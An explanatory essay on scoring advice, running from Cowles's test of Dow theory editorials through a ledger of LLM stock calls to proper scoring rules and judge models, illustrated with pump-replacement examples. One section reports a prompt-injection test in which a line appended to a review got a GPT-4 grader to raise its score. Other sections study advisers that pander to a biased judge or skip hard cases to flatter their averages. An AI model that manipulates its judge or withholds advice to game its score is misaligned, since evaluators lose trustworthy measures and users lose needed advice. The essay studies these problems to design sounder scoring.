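Cowles also scored William Peter Hamilton, an editor of *The Wall Street Journal*. Between 1902 and 1929, Hamilton wrote editorials that used the Dow theory, which judges the stock market's direction from patterns in the Dow Jones averages. Cowles calculated that following the editorials would have earned 12% a year, while staying fully invested would have earned 15.5%. He concluded in 1934 that Hamilton had shown no skill, and for decades economists cited the result as evidence that nobody can time the market.

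Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998), in *The Dow Theory*, re-examined the editorials and reached the opposite verdict. They classified the forecasts in 255 of them as bullish, bearish or neutral. According to Catherine Shalen, an economist at the Chicago Board of Trade, they used these calls to build a portfolio of stocks, held long or short, and Treasury bills, which they rebalanced monthly. The portfolio still earned about two percentage points a year less than the market, but its returns varied less, and its alpha (the excess return after adjusting for market risk) was 4.04% a year.

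Cowles compared Hamilton with an investor who was always fully invested, but Hamilton's advice often kept the follower out of stocks, as the 1998 paper's introduction points out (reprinted by the blog Climateer Investing in 2019). Suppose cash earns 4% and stocks earn 14%. Someone who holds stocks for a random half of the time should earn about 9%. A forecaster who is also invested half the time and earns 12% trails the market by two points but earns three points more than that exposure alone would have. Robert Rhea, another Dow theorist, made a similar objection as early as 1933, according to *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices* (Dimand and Veloce, 2010).

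The risk adjustment is right, and Hamilton probably did better than chance. LeCompte's *Classic Research* reports that Hamilton was right about the market's short-term direction about 60% of the time, and more often in falling markets. But his calls mostly followed recent price movements, so a mechanical rule of selling after a fall might have done as well and would be a tougher benchmark than a passive portfolio. Shalen adds that the researchers themselves said the cost of trading stocks would have offset the extra return. Hamilton's editorials may therefore have contained real information that readers at the time couldn't have profited from.

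Brown and colleagues also trained a neural network to imitate Hamilton's calls and tested it on later years. The network beat buying and holding by 4.4 percentage points a year from 1930 to 1997, according to a MarketWatch article that NYU Stern quotes. But its results varied widely from decade to decade, and LeCompte says trading costs rule out large excess returns after 1929.

### Three models that almost always said "buy"

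Language models now produce records of the same kind. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) analyses a ledger of daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. "Sell" made up 1.8% of Claude's 1,109 calls, 8.5% of Gemini's 685 and 27.5% of DeepSeek's 746.

All three models made a call on the same stock on the same day 189 times. These shared calls were unanimous Buys 97.0% of the time when the Nasdaq-100 index had not fallen over the previous 20 days or so, and 95.6% of the time when it had. Across the shared calls with a known outcome, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.96.

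If n calls are equally reliable and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent calls. For the three models this is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.96), or 1.03. A majority vote was accordingly right 59.9% of the time, no better than the models' average of 60.1%. Three independent models with that average would have reached 64.9%.

The correlation follows almost automatically from the unanimity, because models that give the same answer must be right or wrong together. It would be just as high if each model had become optimistic for a separate reason. The ledger also doesn't count "hold" as a call, so it leaves out disagreements between "buy" and "hold". The agreement rate of over 95% therefore covers only cases where all three models took a side, and they probably agreed less often overall.

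In calm periods, a constant recommendation to buy every stock every day would have been right 53.2% of the time. Claude said "buy" almost every time it made a call and was right 48.1% of the time. After a fall, the constant recommendation would have been right 61.9% of the time, and Claude was right 62.8% of the time. Unanimous Buys did better in calm periods, at 61.9%, but there were only 97 of them. Even if those calls had been independent, luck could easily account for their lead of about nine points over the constant recommendation.

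### One policy, two scores

Zhang also devised a trading policy from the models' calls. It buys one lot, a fixed amount of a stock, when a rule combining the three models gives a buy signal, and sells one lot when DeepSeek's call is "sell". It holds at most five lots of any stock. Zhang scored this policy in two ways. The first treats every call as a separate bet lasting about a month. The second measures each day's gain or loss as a share of the amount invested at the time.

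| | Scored per call | Scored as a dollar portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| What has equal weight | Each call | Each day with money invested |
| Meaning of "sell" | A bet that the stock will fall | The end of part of a holding |
| Beta | 0.69 | 1.63 |
| Alpha | 4.90% per 20 days | 51% a year |
| 95% interval for alpha | −0.84% to 6.13% | 1% to 100% |

Scored per call, the policy looks cautious, with a beta well below the market's 1, but in dollars it was far riskier than the market. The two measures differ because per-call scoring counts a Sell as a gain when the stock falls. This gave the Sells a beta of −1.56, which offset most of the Buys' 1.66. But the policy never held a short position. Selling only reduced the follower's holding of a volatile stock, and whatever remained in the portfolio still rose and fell with the market. The policy held stocks on 184 of 194 trading days.

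Scoring the calls as a portfolio also changed the evidence of skill. When each call is scored separately, the interval in the table includes zero, though a second statistical method gives one that doesn't. The portfolio's alpha is just large enough to pass the usual significance test. Two chipmakers, Micron and AMD, produced all of the profit, and without them the alpha is −8% a year. The Sells showed little sign of skill. The stock fell after 58.5% of them, compared with 51.4% for selling a random stock on the same dates, a difference that chance could produce.

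Even the portfolio score can be misleading. The combined rule that supplied the policy's Buys also had an alpha of 51% a year when followed alone, yet it lost $2.37 million on paper. The alpha calculation weights each day equally, so good days with little money invested can outweigh bad days with a lot.

The ledger is weak evidence that the policy works. One person built the system, chose the stocks and tried at least eight versions of the policy on the same data. The ledger covers one market with one sell-off. The policy made 22 purchases after its rules were finalized in July, and luck could easily explain their advantage over random stocks. MohammadpourAzari and colleagues show how easily such rules can fail elsewhere. They settled on trading against a set of predictions after working with 24 stocks, but on 82 new stocks, neither trading against the predictions nor following them beat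 holding equal amounts of each stock. The difference between the two betas in the ledger is much more certain, because it follows from how each method treats a "sell".

### The same choices for pumps

Scoring a long record requires choosing whether to weight each decision equally or by the money at stake. Suppose two advisers each assess nine ordinary pumps and one large pump whose costs are ten times as high, and all ten would fail. A catches the nine ordinary failures and misses the large one, while B does the reverse. On the two-error score, which weights each pump equally, A's average penalty is 0.08 and B's is 0.72. But A's one miss has a regret of 400, while B's nine misses total 360. The equal-weight score better measures how often an adviser judges pumps correctly, but total regret matters more for the plant's budget.

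The same advice can get a different verdict depending on the size of each position and when it is closed. Zhang simulated three ways of following Claude's calls, with $500,000 in each lot.

| Rule | Stock bought | Profit or loss | Per dollar bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on every "buy", never sell | $544.2 million | −$63.86 million | −11.7% |
| Hold at most five lots of a stock | $54.5 million | −$0.43 million | −0.8% |
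| Same limit, and sell a lot when DeepSeek says "sell" | $114.4 million | +$1.47 million | +1.3% |

If the rule could be chosen afterwards, a vendor could advertise a profit and a competitor could advertise a loss of $64 million. The size and exit of each position should therefore be fixed in advance, along with the deadline. For the plant, this means deciding beforehand whether advice about a large pump counts for more and when advice to "leave it" expires.

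The comparison also needs to include always making the same recommendation. In the earlier example of 100 pumps with a 30% risk, replacing them all had a total regret of 700, so an adviser with a total of 650 would have saved the plant only 50 by comparison. Without this baseline, an adviser can appear skilled by saying "buy" throughout a long stock boom or "replace it" at a plant full of worn-out pumps. For stocks, subtracting an index doesn't fully solve the problem, because an adviser can recommend only those that rise faster than the index in a boom. Adjusting for beta removes most of that advantage.

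Correlated calls add less evidence than their number suggests. Ten pumps from one faulty batch may test only a single judgement about a bearing. If every pair of results in a record of 100 pumps has a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the record provides about as much evidence as nine independent pumps. A longer record barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent pumps can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. The earlier estimate that 84 pumps could separate a good adviser from a bad one assumed independent results. With this correlation, no number of pumps would be enough. Adding pumps from other batches and other plants would help much more.

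Overlapping periods cause the same problem over time. The ledger has 930 scored calls by Claude, but they fall on 160 dates and each lasts about 20 trading days, so they cover only about eight separate stretches of the market. Zhang allows for this by resampling whole 20-day blocks instead of individual calls when calculating the intervals.

An adviser can exploit the overlap by repeating a correct call. Suppose it has recommended replacing ten pumps, five of them needlessly, for an average regret of 5. One of the five that do need replacing then starts to shake violently, and the adviser repeats "replace it" ten times before the plant acts. If each message counts as a separate recommendation, the average regret falls to 2.5, although the adviser has told the plant nothing new. Repetition helps less with stocks, because each new call starts from the current price, but a single jump in price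 can still turn 20 daily calls into 20 successes. Cowles's rule prevents both problems because a forecast stands until the adviser changes it, so repeating it adds nothing to the score.

Vague exits are harder to guard against because much advice doesn't specify an exit. In a simplified version of Zhang's policy, the average gain per purchase was 7.9% if the follower sold after 20 trading sessions, 14.9% if they waited for a "sell" recommendation from DeepSeek, and 3.6% if they waited for one from Claude. An adviser who says only "buy" can claim whichever figure is highest. Similarly, an adviser who says "leave the pump for now" can claim success if the pump lasts a month and, if it fails in the fifth week, say that "for now" had already ended. The default deadline in the scored record prevents this.

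## Scoring the text through a reader or a judge model

Coding advice into a fixed record discards most of what the adviser wrote. A scorer can instead have a person or a language model turn the full text into numbers. The scorer can give the text to a reader, ask how likely the pump is to fail, and score the adviser on the reader's answer. Alternatively, a language model can identify the text's claims and score them against what the engineers found.

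### Scoring the reader's forecast

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to be linguistically calibrated, which means that people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts from it. Formally, a reader is a function that takes a question and a text and returns a probability for each possible answer. The model is calibrated for that reader if the answers the reader gives a 40% probability are correct 40% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The definition depends on the reader as well as the model, so the same text could lead an engineer to calibrated forecasts but not a nervous manager.

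In training, the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. This is a strictly proper score, so the model does best when its text leads the reader to the true probabilities.

Band and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B, a small open model. They sampled many of its answers to the same open-ended request and had a larger model merge them into one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They trained the small model to write such paragraphs itself. They then took trivia questions with known answers, turned each into a request for a paragraph on its subject, and rewarded the model according to the forecast a reader made from the paragraph. Using people as readers would have been too expensive, so they used two small models instead. One listed the answers the paragraph suggested, and the other gave each answer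 a probability.

The researchers mainly compared the calibrated model with a version of the same model rewarded only for being correct. Readers of the calibrated model's text made forecasts that were much better calibrated and were right at least as often. This held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. The calibrated model's confidence statements were also reasonably calibrated in short biographies, which it had never trained on. Its calibration was comparable to GPT-4's, although it got far more facts wrong.

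This is good evidence that a model can learn from known answers to write trustworthy confidence statements. But many of the statements were plain percentages, which are easy to read, and the readers were told to ignore what they already knew. The results are weaker evidence about advice like "I'd swap it out soon", the kind of text a plant would need a reader for.

Much of the later work has the model state its own probability, so no reader is needed. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes one such method, RLCR, which adds a Brier score for the model's stated confidence to the usual reward for a correct answer. Rewarding correctness alone gives a confident wrong answer the same score as a cautious wrong answer. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, report that adding the Brier score improves both accuracy and calibration. *LoVeC* (2025)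 uses reinforcement learning to improve the confidence statements in long texts. These methods help a developer who can retrain the adviser, but a plant that receives only prose still has to interpret it.

### A reader who overreacts

Suppose the adviser writes, "The bearing is probably worn and the pump might fail before the shutdown, so I'd replace it now." If a reader takes "might fail" to mean a 30% chance, the adviser's Brier penalty is 0.49 when the pump would have failed and 0.09 when it would have held. The scorer can also ask the reader to make the decision and score the adviser by the regret. At 30% this reader replaces the pump, so the regret is 0 if the pump would have failed and 10 if it would have held.

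Either version rewards plain speaking if the reader gives words their ordinary meaning. If the reader instead exaggerates by squaring the odds the wording conveys, a 30% chance (odds of 3 to 7) becomes about 16% (odds of 9 to 49).

| Wording | Ordinary meaning | What this reader concludes |
|---|---|---|
| "It's unlikely to fail" | 15% | 3% |
| "It might fail" | 30% | 16% |
| "It will probably fail" | 67% | 80% |
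| "It will very likely fail" | 80% | 94% |

An adviser who puts the risk at 80% now expects a Brier penalty of 0.18 for writing "very likely" and 0.16 for "probably", so understating the risk lowers the expected penalty. If the adviser puts the risk at 15%, the expected penalty is 0.142 for "unlikely" and 0.128 for "might", which rewards overstating it.

This can harm other people who follow the advice, although the reader used for scoring ends up with roughly the right probability. A manager who takes "might fail" at its ordinary 30% will replace a pump whose risk is only 15%, for an expected regret of 8.5 instead of 6. A reader who underreacts to confident wording gives the adviser the opposite incentive, to sound surer than it is. Before using a reader, the scorer should therefore check that the reader's forecasts match those of the plant's own managers on the same texts.

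### ElicitationGPT

Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, use a language model to extract claims and a formula to score them. They designed the method for courses in which students review each other's homework, and they treat the instructor's review of the same homework as the truth. In the pump example, the adviser's text replaces the student's review, and the engineers' report on the dismantled pump replaces the instructor's.

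1. Gather the engineers' reports on similar pumps and have the model summarize them as a list of points, such as "the pump would have failed before the shutdown", "the bearing is worn" and "the seal leaks". The model can also group the points into topics.
2. Ask the model whether each report agrees or disagrees with each point. The share of reports that agree is the prior for that point.
3. Ask the model whether the adviser's text agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't mention it.
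4. Score each point with a proper scoring rule and average the results.

If the adviser doesn't mention a point, the scorer treats that as "I don't know" and uses the prior as the adviser's belief. But a point the instructor doesn't mention counts as a favourable verdict, because instructors usually write down the faults they find. If the engineers at a plant never looked at the seal, their silence would count as a verdict that the seal was sound, and an adviser who had correctly warned of a leak would lose points.

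Wu and Hartline's tests use a V-shaped scoring rule. For a point with a prior p of at most one half, the scores are as follows.

| Adviser's text | Point is true | Point is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 1 | 1/2 − p/(2(1 − p)) |
| Disagrees | 0 | 1/2 + p/(2(1 − p)) |
| Doesn't mention it | 1/2 | 1/2 |

These values follow from the formula in Wu's dissertation, *Trustworthy AI* (2025). The tables in the dissertation and the 2024 paper swap the two scores for wrong answers, which would make the rule improper.

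Suppose 20% of similar pumps would have failed. Agreeing that this one will fail then scores 1 if it would have and 0.375 if not, and disagreeing scores 0 or 0.625. The adviser's sentence agrees with the points about failure and the bearing and doesn't mention the seal. If the engineers find a worn bearing and a pump that would have failed, the three scores are 1, 1 and 0.5, for an average of 0.83. If the bearing was worn but the pump would have held, the average is 0.63. (This assumes that fewer than half of similar pumps have worn bearings.)

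Counting "might fail" as agreement is questionable. Wu and Hartline assume that a student either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing. That is reasonable when the mistake is on the page, but pump advisers rarely know the truth. Wu's dissertation interprets the three possible answers more loosely, as a belief above, below or equal to the prior.

On that reading, the V-shaped rule is a two-error score with the prior as its threshold, so it ignores the plant's costs, as Peirce's skill measure does. To score the point about failure, the plant should instead use the two-error score with its own threshold.

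### Agreement with human graders

Wu and Hartline tested the method with GPT-4 on 628 reviews from three university classes. They ranked the students by their average score and compared the ranking with the instructor's. The most consistent of four versions scored only the two topics with the most points, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the instructor's in all three classes. Simply asking GPT-4 for a grade gave a higher correlation in the two undergraduate classes (0.84 and 0.73) and a lower one in the graduate class (0.43).

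Scores from the same version of ElicitationGPT agreed better with the students' overall course grades (0.59 to 0.65) than the instructor's scores for the reviews did (0.47 to 0.55). This may mean that its scores were less noisy than the instructor's. But the classes had only 23, 24 and 12 students, so chance could explain the difference.

A proper score can still reward things that no human grader cares about. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore fits the score to human grades. Each point has six possible scores, one for each combination of the three answers and the two truths. A program chooses these numbers to match the instructor's grades as closely as possible while keeping the rule proper. The resulting score can give a lot of weight to whether an algorithm is correct and almost none to whether the write-up is clear. The paper also changes how the method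 scores points the instructor's review doesn't mention, averaging over the prior instead of assuming a favourable verdict.

On 22 assignments from the two undergraduate classes, the fitted score correlated at 0.72 with the instructor's grades for individual reviews, compared with 0.29 for the unfitted method. A language model that graded the reviews directly reached 0.55. Each assignment had only about 23 reviews, and there were six numbers to fit for every point, so a program could match the grades closely without learning anything general. As a safeguard, Wu's dissertation describes leaving each review out when fitting the rule that scores it.

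This is decent evidence that a proper score can agree with a human grader, but it doesn't show that the grader was right. A plant has less need for such fitting because it can set the weights from its costs.

### How accurate the extraction has to be

These scores are proper only if the extraction is accurate enough. The requirement is fairly loose when a text can only agree, disagree or stay silent on each point. Lu and colleagues state that the method remains proper if the model misreads any given claim less than half the time and reads the truth perfectly. If the model reverses a claim 20% of the time, an honest text gets the honest score in 80% of cases and the opposite score in the rest. A false text gets those scores in the reverse proportions, so the honest text still scores higher on average. The list of points can also include bad choices, which make the score less useful but don't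 reward lying.

The requirement is stricter when the model has to extract a probability. Wu proves that if the extracted probability is off by ε on average, an adviser can gain at most 2ε by misreporting, on a score from 0 to 1. With an average error of 5 percentage points, that limit is 0.1. This is more than the 0.06 that an adviser who puts the risk at 30% when the prior is 20% expects to gain by saying "it will fail" instead of saying nothing.

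Even if the model extracts claims badly, an adviser that hasn't looked at the pump can't expect to beat the score for "I don't know", no matter what it writes. This is because its text can't be related to what the engineers will find, and a formula, not the model, turns the extracted claims into a score.

### An adviser that influences its own judge

The guarantee no longer holds if the scorer replaces the formula with a language model that reads both texts and gives a grade. Wu and Hartline tested this with GPT-4 by adding an instruction to the end of a student's review. Demanding full marks worked until they warned the model about manipulation. Asking for a "slightly higher score" worked in nearly every case despite the warning, and raised the average grade by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Newer judges may resist this crude trick, but an adviser could learn subtler ones during training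 without anyone intending it.

Della Penna works out how much influence of this kind a payment scheme can tolerate. The adviser's text should affect what the plant does, but not the verdict that determines the adviser's pay. The leakage, ε, is the largest possible difference in the probability of any verdict between the judge's actual verdict and a reference verdict that doesn't depend on the adviser's own text. The reward for honesty is how much more an honest text earns than the best dishonest one. Leakage reduces this reward by at most 2Lε, where L is the difference between the highest and lowest payment, because it can lower the pay for the honest text by up to Lε and raise the pay for the dishonest one by the same amount.

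Suppose the plant tests an adviser on pumps it will replace anyway. A judge model reads the engineers' notes and the advice, then rules on whether each pump would have failed. The adviser gets 80 for correct advice, 60 for a needless "replace it" and 0 for a missed failure. These payments equal 80 minus 100 times the two-error score. If the judge is accurate and a pump has a 10% risk of failure, the expected payment is 72 for "leave it" and 62 for "replace it", so the adviser gains 10 by honestly saying "leave it".

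| Judge | "Leave it" | "Replace it" | Reward for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 72 | 62 | 10 |
| Rules "failed" 10 points too often after alarming advice to replace | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Always rules "failed" 10 points too often | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Always rules "failed" 15 points too often | 60 | 65 | −5 |

In the second row, the adviser manipulates the judge. In the last two, the judge has a fixed bias, and the adviser can pander by giving answers that match it. Pandering is the bigger danger because a biased judge also gives the honest answer a lower score. Della Penna's abstract attributes half of the 2Lε to manipulation and half to pandering, but this split doesn't always hold. In the paper's own example, a fixed bias accounts for the full 2Lε without any manipulation.

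With a leakage of 10 points, the bound is 2 × 80 × 0.1 = 16. This is more than the 10 that honesty earns, so the plant has no guarantee that honesty is rewarded. For this pump, the guarantee requires a leakage below 6.25 points. Any leakage removes the guarantee for the closest decisions, where honesty earns almost nothing. With a leakage of 5 points, the guarantee fails for risks between 12% and 28%, but bad advice in that range adds at most 4 to the plant's expected regret.

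### Why paying more doesn't help

Doubling every payment doubles the reward for honesty, but it also doubles L, and with it the maximum loss from leakage. With the judge who is biased by 15 points, the adviser's gain from lying would rise from 5 to 10. Larger payments can overcome only interests outside the payment scheme. Suppose leakage of 5 points leaves at least 2 of the reward of 10 for honesty, and the adviser's vendor gains 3 from every "replace it" because such reports help it sell pumps elsewhere. Multiplying the payments by more than 1.5 would then make honesty more profitable than lying.

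### Reducing the leakage

The simplest remedy is to have the judge reach its verdict from the engineers' notes alone, without seeing the text that the verdict will be used to score. Splitting the work into two prompts isn't enough if the second prompt includes a summary that the adviser wrote. Hiding the text also doesn't correct a fixed bias, such as a tendency to find failures too often. To correct that, the plant has to compare the judge's rulings with the engineers' own.

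If there are no engineers' notes, the verdict can come from other advisers. Della Penna compares two ways of doing this in a simple model where each adviser is right 70% of the time. If the plant pays everyone according to a joint record that includes their own report, honesty adds at most 26% of the payment range to an adviser's expected payment when five advisers judge the same fact, and at most 3% when 21 do, because one report rarely changes the majority. If it pays each adviser for matching the majority of the others, honesty adds 23% with five advisers and 37% with 21. The model assumes that advisers make mistakes independently, but copies of the same language model would often agree on the same wrong answer and be paid for it.

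Engineers can also audit a random share a of cases, replacing the judge's ruling with their own, which reduces the leakage to (1 − a)ε. With the original leakage of 10 points, the plant has to audit more than 37.5% of cases to guarantee that honesty has a higher expected score than lying for the pump with a 10% risk. The adviser must not be able to predict or influence which cases are audited, or it will lie only in the others.

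Finally, the plant can limit how sensitive the judge is to the adviser's text. Della Penna does this with differential privacy, a standard borrowed from data protection. If no change to the text can raise the probability of any ruling by more than a factor of 1.05, the leakage is at most 1 − 1/1.05, or 4.8 points. The limit has to be built into the system, because rewriting the advice and asking the judge again can reveal leakage but can't rule out a more effective wording.

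The usual way to meet this standard is to add randomness. Replacing half of the rulings with coin tosses halves the leakage, but it also halves the information the rulings give about the pumps. The plant then has to double the payments to restore the reward for honesty, which returns 2Lε to its original value. It is better to restrict only what the judge sees of the advice, for instance by showing it a list of extracted claims, so that the engineers' notes keep their full weight.

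## One hundred recommendations scored under every scheme

We can compare the schemes by applying them all to the same example, a plant with 100 vibrating pumps. As before, replacing a pump costs 10 and a failure in service costs 50. Sixty pumps have a 5% chance of failing, thirty have a 30% chance and ten have an 80% chance. The advisers below all know these risks, so they differ only in what they recommend. Engineers inspect every pump the plant removes.

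| Group | Expected failures | Regret if the plant replaces them all | Regret if it leaves them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pumps at 5% | 3 | 57 × 10 = 570 | 3 × 40 = 120 |
| 30 pumps at 30% | 9 | 21 × 10 = 210 | 9 × 40 = 360 |
| 10 pumps at 80% | 8 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 8 × 40 = 320 |

The threshold is 20%, so an honest adviser leaves the first group and replaces the other two. Its expected regret is 120 + 210 + 20 = 350. In hindsight, its advice is right for 57 + 9 + 8 = 74 pumps.

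An adviser that never recommends a replacement is right for 80 pumps and has a regret of 120 + 360 + 320 = 800. One that maximises accuracy follows the more likely outcome, so it recommends replacing only the last ten. It is right for 57 + 21 + 8 = 86 pumps and has a regret of 120 + 360 + 20 = 500. One that always recommends a replacement is right for 20 pumps and also has a regret of 800 (570 + 210 + 20).

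The next table adds the two-error score, which is the regret divided by 50, and two schemes that use only the result of the plant's action. The first is the reversed Brier score for an honest prediction about the recommended action. Each replacement scores 1, because a new pump never fails here. Leaving a pump scores 0.905, 0.58 or 0.68 on average, depending on its group. The honest adviser therefore gets 60 × 0.905 + 40 = 94.3. The second is the share rule, which pays 0.50 per pump minus 1% of the plant's costs. The honest adviser's plant spends 400 on replacements and 150 on failures, so the pay is 50 − 5.5 = 44.5.

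| Adviser | Right in hindsight | Regret | Two-error penalty | Brier score of followed actions | Share-rule pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 74% | 350 | 7 | 94.3 | 44.5 |
| Accuracy maximiser | 86% | 500 | 10 | 81.7 | 43 |
| Never replace | 80% | 800 | 16 | 78.5 | 40 |
| Always replace | 20% | 800 | 16 | 100 | 40 |

The honest adviser ranks third by accuracy and second by Brier score, behind an adviser that costs the plant 450 more. The two-error score and the share rule rank the advisers correctly.

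These are averages, and one batch of 100 pumps can come out differently. The honest adviser and the accuracy maximiser disagree only about the middle group, where the honest one has the lower regret if at least seven of the thirty pumps would fail. If failures are independent, that happens 84% of the time, the two tie 8% of the time, and the accuracy maximiser does better the other 8%. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a similar figure for forecasting contests, where a forecaster whose probabilities are 10% off has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

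The plant asks whether each pump will fail and sets a confidence target of 0.75, so a wrong answer loses 3 points. The honest adviser expects 0.8 points for each pump with a 5% chance of failing and 0.2 for each with an 80% chance. It abstains on the middle group, so its expected total is 50 points. The plant's regret depends on what the manager does when the adviser says "I don't know". It is 350 if the manager replaces those pumps and 500 if the manager leaves them.

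### Stakes and text

In the betting scheme, failure tickets again cost 0.2. Under the quadratic rule, an honest stake earns, on average, half the square of the difference between the adviser's risk estimate and that price. A bluffer gives the same advice but stakes as if it were certain, so it buys 0.8 tickets whenever it recommends a replacement and sells 0.2 tickets otherwise.

| Rule and stake | 60 pumps at 5% | 30 pumps at 30% | 10 pumps at 80% | Total |
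|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, honest stake | 60 × 0.01125 = 0.675 | 30 × 0.005 = 0.15 | 10 × 0.18 = 1.8 | 2.625 |
| Quadratic, staked as if certain | 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 | 30 × (−0.24) = −7.2 | 10 × 0.16 = 1.6 | −5.0 |
| Linear, full stake of 1 | 60 × 0.15 = 9 | 30 × 0.1 = 3 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 18 |
| Linear, stake equal to belief minus price | 60 × 0.0225 = 1.35 | 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 | 10 × 0.36 = 3.6 | 5.25 |

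The bluffer and the honest adviser both have a regret of 350, so the two-error score doesn't distinguish them, but their quadratic scores differ by 7.6. Nearly all of the bluffer's loss comes from the middle group, where it correctly recommends replacement but sounds too sure. The linear rule instead favors overconfidence, giving 18 to an adviser that always stakes the maximum and 5.25 to one whose stakes carry information. Under Kelly betting, the honest adviser's expected log growth over the 100 pumps is 14.8, while the bluffer goes bankrupt at its first mistake.

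If the scorer uses a reader's forecast instead, the total Brier penalty is 10.75 when the reader understands the adviser's words as intended. With the earlier reader, who squares the odds, the penalty for honest wording rises to 11.7. The adviser can bring it back to 10.75 by choosing words that this reader will misread as the right probabilities.

ElicitationGPT's V-shaped formula, applied to the extracted claim about failure, gives the honest adviser 61.25. An adviser who says nothing or always gives the same answer scores 50. The formula works well for these pumps partly by luck, because it uses the share of pumps that fail as its threshold, and that share happens to equal the plant's 20% threshold.

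A judge model's errors can make honest advice score lower than always recommending replacement. With the earlier scores of 80 for correct advice, 60 for a needless replacement and 0 for a missed failure, the honest adviser gets 7,300 under an accurate judge. If the judge finds failures 20 percentage points too often, the honest adviser gets 6,500 and "always replace" gets 6,800.

### The adviser that skips the hard pumps

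An adviser that gives honest advice about 70 pumps and none about the 30 in the middle group has a total regret of 120 + 20 = 140, or 2.0 per scored call. The honest adviser that answered every time averages 3.5. Anyone who compares the two averages will choose the adviser that gave no advice on the pumps where the plant most needed it.

An adviser can lower its average regret by skipping any pump whose expected regret is above that average. Starting from an average of 3.5, it would skip every pump with a risk between about 9% and 65%. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove the same for the Brier score in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. A forecaster whose average is p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know the probability exactly. The honest adviser's average Brier penalty is 0.1075, so the skipped range would run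 from 12% to 88%, which includes the ten pumps that will probably fail.

Differences in how often models decline to answer can affect scores more than differences in what they know. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about people, places and things, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave factually correct answers 38.8% of the time. Llama's hallucination rate was 30% and Gemma's was 59%, because Llama declined to answer more often. Declining is an advantage when a user can look the fact up elsewhere, but not when the advice is about a pump, which stays in service without a recommendation.

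The remedy is to score silence as whatever the decision maker would otherwise have done. For this plant, that is "leave it", which adds 360 to the silent adviser's regret, for a total of 500. Other defaults in use for missing forecasts would score the same adviser quite differently.

| What the scorer assumes about the 30 skipped pumps | Regret added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 140 |
| Average performance, 3.5 per pump | 105 | 245 |
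| A 50% risk, which implies "replace it" | 210 | 350 |
| "Leave it" | 360 | 500 |

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) scores unattempted questions as average performance. That still favours the silent adviser here, since the pumps it skipped are harder than average. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasting, fills in 50% for some missing forecasts and the crowd's forecast for others. It treats a missing forecast as a model error, and the top models had no missing forecasts. But an adviser that stays silent on purpose would get credit for the default's advice, which is correct here.

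A score of zero for silence is fair if zero means "no better than having no adviser". The quadratic stake rule has this property, and skipping the middle group lowers the honest total from 2.625 to 2.475. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) also scores unanswered questions as zero in a simulation where AI agents forecast three months of news. Qwen3.6 Plus forecast only 36.7% of the questions, but it and the other open-weight models still scored below zero in their standard set-ups, so they would have scored higher by forecasting nothing.

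When abstentions score zero in this way, an adviser that never answers can still rank well among weak advisers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) subtracts wrong answers from right ones on 6,000 difficult factual questions and counts an abstention as zero. A model that never answered would have come fourth of the 36 tested in 2025. The lowest attempt rate among those tested was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

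Scorers can also ask for the advice the adviser held back. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) let a model abstain, then made it give its best guess anyway. Told that it could say "I don't know", GPT-5 mini answered 29% of a set of obscure factual questions. It abstained on 88% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also on 53% of those it would have got right.

Zong and colleagues add the share of errors withheld to the share of correct answers given, then subtract 1, so that random silence scores 0 and silence on exactly the wrong answers scores 1. The adviser that skips the middle group scores well, at 0.69, if its forced advice for that group is "replace it", because it withholds 21 of its 26 mistakes and gives 65 of its 74 correct recommendations. Yet a plant that leaves those pumps in service when the adviser is silent pays an extra 150. The measure counts mistakes without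 weighing their cost, so evaluators should apply the two-error score to the forced recommendations instead.

Another check is to compare advisers on equal numbers of calls. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares error rates at matched coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. If we count only the honest adviser's 70 largest stakes, we leave out exactly the middle group, and its average regret falls to 2.0, matching the silent adviser's, so the silent adviser had no extra skill. A minimum number of answers is a weaker safeguard. When the forecasting platform Metaculus awards accuracy medals, it divides a forecaster's total by at least 30 questions' worth of forecasts, according to its *Medals FAQ*. That stops someone from winning with one lucky answer, but an adviser that covers 70 pumps far exceeds that minimum.

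Silence needs more careful scoring when the score is also the training signal. If regret counts only when the adviser speaks, saying nothing gets a perfect total of zero. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" that several groups have met when they penalised errors in training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) responds by cutting the reward for refusing when the model refuses too often across a batch of questions, down to −1 in severe cases. *TIAR* (2026) instead lowers the reward for abstaining on questions the model more often answers correctly. Scoring silence as "leave it" has a similar effect for the plant, using the plant's own costs. Silence about a pump at 80% costs 32 on average, while a recommendation to replace it costs 2.

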